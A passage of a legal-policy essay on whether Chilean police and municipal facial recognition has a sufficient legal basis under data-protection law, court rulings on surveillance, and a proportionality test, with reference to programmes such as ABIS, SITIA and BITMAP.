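The police don't need consent in the way a mall does, because Article 20 of Law 19.628 lets a public body process personal data without it if the body acts within its legal powers. Finding people wanted by the courts is clearly police work, so the dispute is about how specific those powers have to be. Defenders of the cameras can argue that a general duty to protect public safety covers facial recognition. Critics want Congress to authorise the technology expressly and limit its use.

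The critics have a good argument from the wording of the law, because article 20 also requires public bodies to follow the law's earlier rules, including article 10, under which sensitive data needs statutory authorisation or consent. In his essay for Hive Mind on the Las Condes cameras, Garay reads article 10 as making mass face scanning illegal until Congress legislates. A municipality could reply that article 20 is itself the authorisation, but on that reading article 10 would hardly restrict public bodies, because they would already have permission for anything within their powers.

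### The balloon and drone rulings

Non-governmental organisations challenged municipal surveillance in court in 2016 and 2017, and lost both times. In the first case, they argued that a balloon with cameras could film inside people's flats, that municipalities had no such policing power, and that the intrusion was disproportionate. The Supreme Court ruled for the municipality. In the passage Contreras quotes, it reasoned that public safety had become "a relevant municipal function".

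The court allowed the municipality to film private spaces only when pursuing a crime, and required an inspector to certify every month that the cameras had captured no private spaces. It also required the municipality to destroy recordings after 30 days unless they showed an offence or other misconduct, and allowed people to ask to see recordings of themselves.

In the second case, about drones, the appeal court accepted that filming people is data processing, but held that the municipalities' public-safety function, combined with article 20, permitted it. It also held that the flights did not harm privacy in public places, because the municipality had regulated and announced them. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in a single phrase, without giving its own reasons.

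Contreras argues that neither ruling identified a proper legal basis. Under the case law of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, only an act of the legislature can restrict a right, and Contreras adds that the act must be precise. A duty to promote public safety doesn't specify which devices a municipality may fly or how long it may keep the pictures. Contreras also rejects the argument that the flights were announced, since people who know about a camera haven't necessarily agreed to it.

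Other writers have called this line of criticism formalistic, with some justification, because the court's conditions protected residents more than any statute on surveillance did. But the CPLT's audits suggest that the conditions worked poorly in practice. In Las Condes, staff kept the operations room door permanently open. The municipality of Quintero had no surveillance manual, let private contractors run its system and used it for traffic as well as security.

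The rulings are also weak authority for facial recognition because both cases were about filming. Filming a crowd leaves most people unidentified, whereas facial recognition measures every face it detects. The court did not decide whether a general safety function is enough to justify processing sensitive data, and in its 2025 Worldcoin ruling it treated biometric data as sensitive. A municipality could still cite the balloon case to defend face scanning, but it would be asking the court to go well beyond that ruling.

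Congress has since passed a law specifically for airports, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.734* (2025), which authorises biometric technology to identify air passengers. It expressly lets the PDI use facial recognition for this, according to Guerrero's *Nueva Ley N° 21.734 que autoriza el uso de tecnologias biometricas* (2025). The PDI runs no migration control on domestic flights, so the bill proposed biometric checks on those flights under the civil aviation authority, according to a document published by Diario Constitucional (2024).

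Lawmakers have also moved to expand police use of DNA. In October 2026, El Ciudadano's *Congreso pone fin al monopolio del SML en el cotejo de ADN* reported that the Chamber of Deputies had approved, with 122 votes in favour, a bill letting both police forces compare DNA directly instead of relying on the state forensic service.

The PDI probably would not have needed the airport law if a general policing power already covered biometrics. This isn't conclusive, because legislatures sometimes spell out existing powers to prevent lawsuits. But the law does show that requiring a specific statute is practical. There is no known equivalent for street cameras.

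### Viollier on police hacking

Viollier's signed work on police powers concerns claims of hacking rather than facial recognition. In August 2018 he submitted a memorandum to the congressional inquiry into Operación Huracán, a scandal involving the intelligence branch of Carabineros, Chile's uniformed police. He argued that courts cannot use evidence obtained by methods that the criminal procedure code does not allow.

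He returned to the case in *Cuando el Estado hackea* (2019), an article he wrote with the lawyer Valeria Ortega Romo. In 2017 Carabineros detained eight Mapuche community members, relying mainly on WhatsApp and Telegram messages that officers claimed to have intercepted. Carabineros changed its account of the method several times and finally said it had used malware called Antorcha. Its supposed inventor later admitted that Antorcha had never existed. The congressional inquiry concluded that the intelligence unit had staged the operation to incriminate Mapuche people.

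Viollier Bonvin and Ortega Romo argue that the state may restrict a fundamental right only if the legislature has expressly and precisely authorised it. They find such authorisation in the criminal procedure code's rule on intercepting communications. The rule requires well-founded suspicion based on specific facts, an offence serious enough to count as a *crimen*, and proof that the interception is indispensable to the investigation. A judge must approve the interception beforehand. The intelligence law is much looser, since one provision covers "any other technological systems" that transmit, store or process information.

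They argue that even a lawful power to hack would not justify surveillance malware, because the malware exposes almost all of a person's private life and lets the police alter what is on the phone. They recommend limiting hacking powers to the least intrusive method available, with independent audits and regular published statistics.

Much of this reasoning also applies to facial recognition. A general duty to keep order is at least as vague as the intelligence law, and scanning a crowd isn't based on suspicion of any individual. But the Chilean constitution has a specific rule for private communications, which the state may intercept only in the cases and forms determined by law, while a face seen in the street falls under the broader protection of private life and personal data. Malware also reveals far more about one person than a face scan does.

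Viollier's argument about evidence is weaker when police use the cameras to find fugitives. If officers arrest someone on an existing warrant, prosecutors don't need the face match at trial. If the match were their evidence that a suspect had been at a crime scene, a defence lawyer could use Viollier's argument to challenge it.

Viollier is not known to have commented on police facial recognition, any of the programmes described below, or the biometric rules in Chile's AI bill.

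### Scanning everyone to find a few

Scanning everyone who passes a city's cameras to find people with outstanding arrest warrants would have to satisfy a three-step proportionality test, even if a statute authorized it. Pérez Trench applies this test to facial recognition in *Los sistemas de reconocimiento facial* and accepts that such systems can have a very important role in public safety.

To meet the suitability requirement, the scanning has to help find wanted people. The best evidence that it can do this comes from Buenos Aires, where about 1,500 of the 1,648 people detained after alerts had warrants against them. Critics of the technology should acknowledge this as a serious result.

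The Chilean evidence is much weaker. Hive Mind reports that Las Condes and Lo Barnechea paid US$582,880 for software from the French company Idemia. It recognised ten possible suspects in its first year, at about US$58,000 each, though mask-wearing made that a bad year for a trial. According to Contreras, both municipalities said that no criminal complaints had relied on images from their earlier balloons in 2016.

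In Vitacura, another wealthy municipality in eastern Santiago, violent robberies fell by 60% between January and September compared with the same months a year earlier, according to prosecutors' data in an undated report by Mediabanco. Police made arrests in 22% of violent robbery cases, against 6% across the Santiago region. The mayor, Camila Merino, credited prompt reporting, technology and well-trained staff. The figures do not show how much cameras contributed, let alone facial recognition.

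Merino also says, in another report by Mediabanco, that security is residents' main demand across the region. That is a good reason for the state to act, but it doesn't show whether residents would accept having their own faces scanned.

Overall, facial recognition probably passes the suitability step, though mostly because of results from abroad.

To meet the necessity test, the city must also show that no less intrusive measure would work as well. Police could visit a fugitive's relatives, watch a known address, or use ordinary cameras and search the recordings only after a crime. Supporters could plausibly argue that only a live search can find some fugitives, such as those who move often or whose whereabouts are unknown, but the city would have to show how many there are.

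In its information request about a national camera system, Derechos Digitales asked the government for studies justifying facial recognition over measures less harmful to fundamental rights and comparing their effects on crime. No such Chilean study is known. Without one, it is hard to see how permanent scanning of a whole district could pass this step.

**Balance.** Finally, the benefit must be worth the intrusion. If the 20 cameras in Las Condes and Lo Barnechea had together scanned 20,000 faces a day, the invented figure used earlier, they would have made 7.3 million scans a year, or 730,000 for each possible suspect. Many people would have been scanned repeatedly, but very few of the people scanned would have been under suspicion.

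Proportionality depends partly on what the system keeps. If it deletes every unmatched template within a second, the harm to each passer-by is small, and a supporter can compare the system to an officer glancing at a crowd with a photograph in hand. The comparison fails if the system keeps the templates or records who passed and when, because no officer could remember the movements of a whole city.

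Whether live scanning is proportionate also depends heavily on the watchlist. Scanning one station for an afternoon to find a few people wanted for murder is much easier to justify than using permanent cameras to look for anyone with an unpaid fine. Anyone who rejects all live scanning has to explain why even the first use is excessive. A general policing power does not distinguish between the two, which is a practical reason for wanting a statute that limits the offences, the places and the storage of data.

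Garay argues in Hive Mind that mass scanning contradicts the presumption of innocence. This seems overstated as a legal claim, since a scan does not convict anyone or shift the burden of proof at trial. It is more convincing as an objection to searching people without individual suspicion. Chilean law already requires such suspicion before the police intercept a phone call.

### Protest and a system that works

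Crime figures also leave out people who have a lawful reason to avoid identification. Radiocable's *El rostro no es un dato cualquiera* (2026), an article about a United Nations rapporteur's warning in June 2026, gives the example of someone who walks through a peaceful demonstration without carrying a sign or shouting. A camera identifies the person and stores their face in a police database without their knowledge. Someone who expects this may stay at home, even though the police have not stopped anyone.

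Chileans have reason to take this hypothetical example seriously. According to a submission published by APC, an international network of digital rights groups, Carabineros repressed social protest so brutally that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights condemned the excessive force. The commission visited Chile in January 2020 to examine what had happened. A promise that the cameras are used only to find fugitives is unlikely to reassure protesters who distrust the police because of this, especially if no law prevents officers from changing the watchlist.

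More accurate software would make this problem worse because it could let the authorities follow anyone they chose. In Hive Mind, Garay asks whether anyone would be discussing the Las Condes system if it had recognised 100 or 10,000 people instead of ten. Failures waste money and lead to wrongful stops, but he worries that complaints about them distract from the larger question of whether the state should be able to identify people in public at all.

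Garay is right that accuracy cannot make up for a missing legal basis. But accuracy counts in the proportionality test, because a more accurate system helps police find more fugitives and stop fewer innocent people. His conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that the power to identify everyone is dangerous enough to outweigh those gains. The claim is most convincing for permanent cameras under weak supervision, which the CPLT's audits give some reason to expect in Chile. It is less convincing for a short search that uses a narrow list and deletes the data immediately.

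Garay also says that if society did want facial recognition in public space, a debate in Congress could at least set limits and controls.

### Practice up to December 2026

In May 2019 the government announced Calle Segura ("Safe Street"), a national programme of drones and 1,000 surveillance cameras. Contreras quotes an official reply from January 2020 saying that 130 of the cameras would have the "capacity to perform future facial recognition".

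The intended use is clearer from Derechos Digitales' information request, which refers to identifying people with outstanding arrest warrants. That would normally mean live matching against a watchlist. Derechos Digitales also asked whether the system might work the other way round, raising an alert for anyone who is *not* in the database. It asked for the legal basis for these uses, and no specific statute for the programme is known.

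It is unclear whether SITIA, the state's newer platform linking public and private cameras, matches faces live or searches recordings afterwards. No statute specific to it is known either, so it presumably relies on general public-safety powers. BioBioChile's *Instalarán pórticos con IA y cámaras con reconocimiento facial* (2026) reported in July that authorities would install facial recognition cameras at the entrances to Chiloé, an island in southern Chile. It is not known whether those cameras will connect to SITIA.

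The PDI's biometric identification system, ABIS, is the clearest case of police use of facial recognition in the street. According to Biometric Update's *Chile launches biometric identification system, aims to tackle organized crime*, ABIS compares faces, fingerprints and palm prints with records held by the civil registry, the PDI and Interpol. The government launched it in 2022 for 27 police units in the Santiago region, at a cost of 4.9 billion pesos. Its stated uses were migration, forensics and "daily control".

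In July 2026 PDI officers demonstrated ABIS during a migration check outside Cal y Canto station in Santiago, as Chilevisión's *Desde el aeropuerto hasta la vía pública* reported. The system identifies people on the spot, but an officer must stop a person before checking their fingerprints, so it is much less sweeping than a camera that scans everyone leaving the station. The main risk is then in how officers choose whom to stop, because they could disproportionately choose people who look or sound foreign.

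The legal authority for the street checks is less clear than for those at the airport. Chilean police have a general power to stop people and check their identity, and the PDI is responsible for migration control. A court that followed the drone ruling might find those powers sufficient. But the airport law covers air passengers, and it doesn't obviously extend to someone stopped outside a metro station.

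The government has defended similar checks at the northern border, where it began recording the faces, fingerprints and voices of people entering Chile. Al Navío's *Comienza el control migratorio con registro biométrico en la frontera de Chile* quotes Manuel Monsalve, then undersecretary of the interior, who called the register a security tool for identifying people who might later commit an offence. It would also help the authorities obtain these people's records from other countries. This is useful when someone arrives without papers, but the register also includes many people who will never commit an offence.

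The records may now also be shared with the United States. On 1 December 2026 Chile joined BITMAP, a biometric programme run by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Del Valle (2026), in *Chile entregará datos biométricos a Estados Unidos mediante el programa BITMAP*, reports that US agencies can check the data against FBI and Defense Department records and keep it for up to 75 years. Chile's foreign ministry says the programme will apply in specific circumstances and not as a routine border procedure, but has not said what those circumstances are. It is not known whether ABIS data will be included. If it is, a one-minute check could create a record that lasts for the rest of someone's life, which would weigh heavily in the proportionality test.

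*Boletín N° 12234-02* (Viollier, 2020), a memorandum to Congress on reforming the intelligence system, discusses a proposed ban on sharing data obtained under the intelligence law with bodies outside that system. Viollier wrote it six years before Chile joined BITMAP.

Vitacura has an agreement with prosecutors that reportedly includes Clearview AI. According to Pulzo's *Clearview AI y la controversia global por el uso de reconocimiento facial* (2026), the company collects photographs and biometric data without consent and has been sanctioned for this in several countries. An investigator typically uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software searches its stored photographs for the same face. Because this identifies people after the event, it doesn't require scanning passers-by, but most of the people in the database are not suspected of anything.

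Prosecutors' power to investigate crimes is a firmer basis for such searches than a mayor's duty to promote safety, but it may still not be enough. Viollier Bonvin and Ortega Romo point out that the criminal procedure code requires a judge's prior approval for any step that restricts a constitutional right, and the constitution protects personal data. It is unclear whether the agreement requires a judge to approve each search.

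In 2024 the government sent Congress an artificial intelligence bill that would restrict live remote biometric identification in public places. It is not known to have become law by December 2026. Its effect on the police would depend mainly on its exceptions for public security. Live scanning now lacks a statutory basis, which a broad exception could provide, though a narrow one could limit scanning to urgent searches for particular people.
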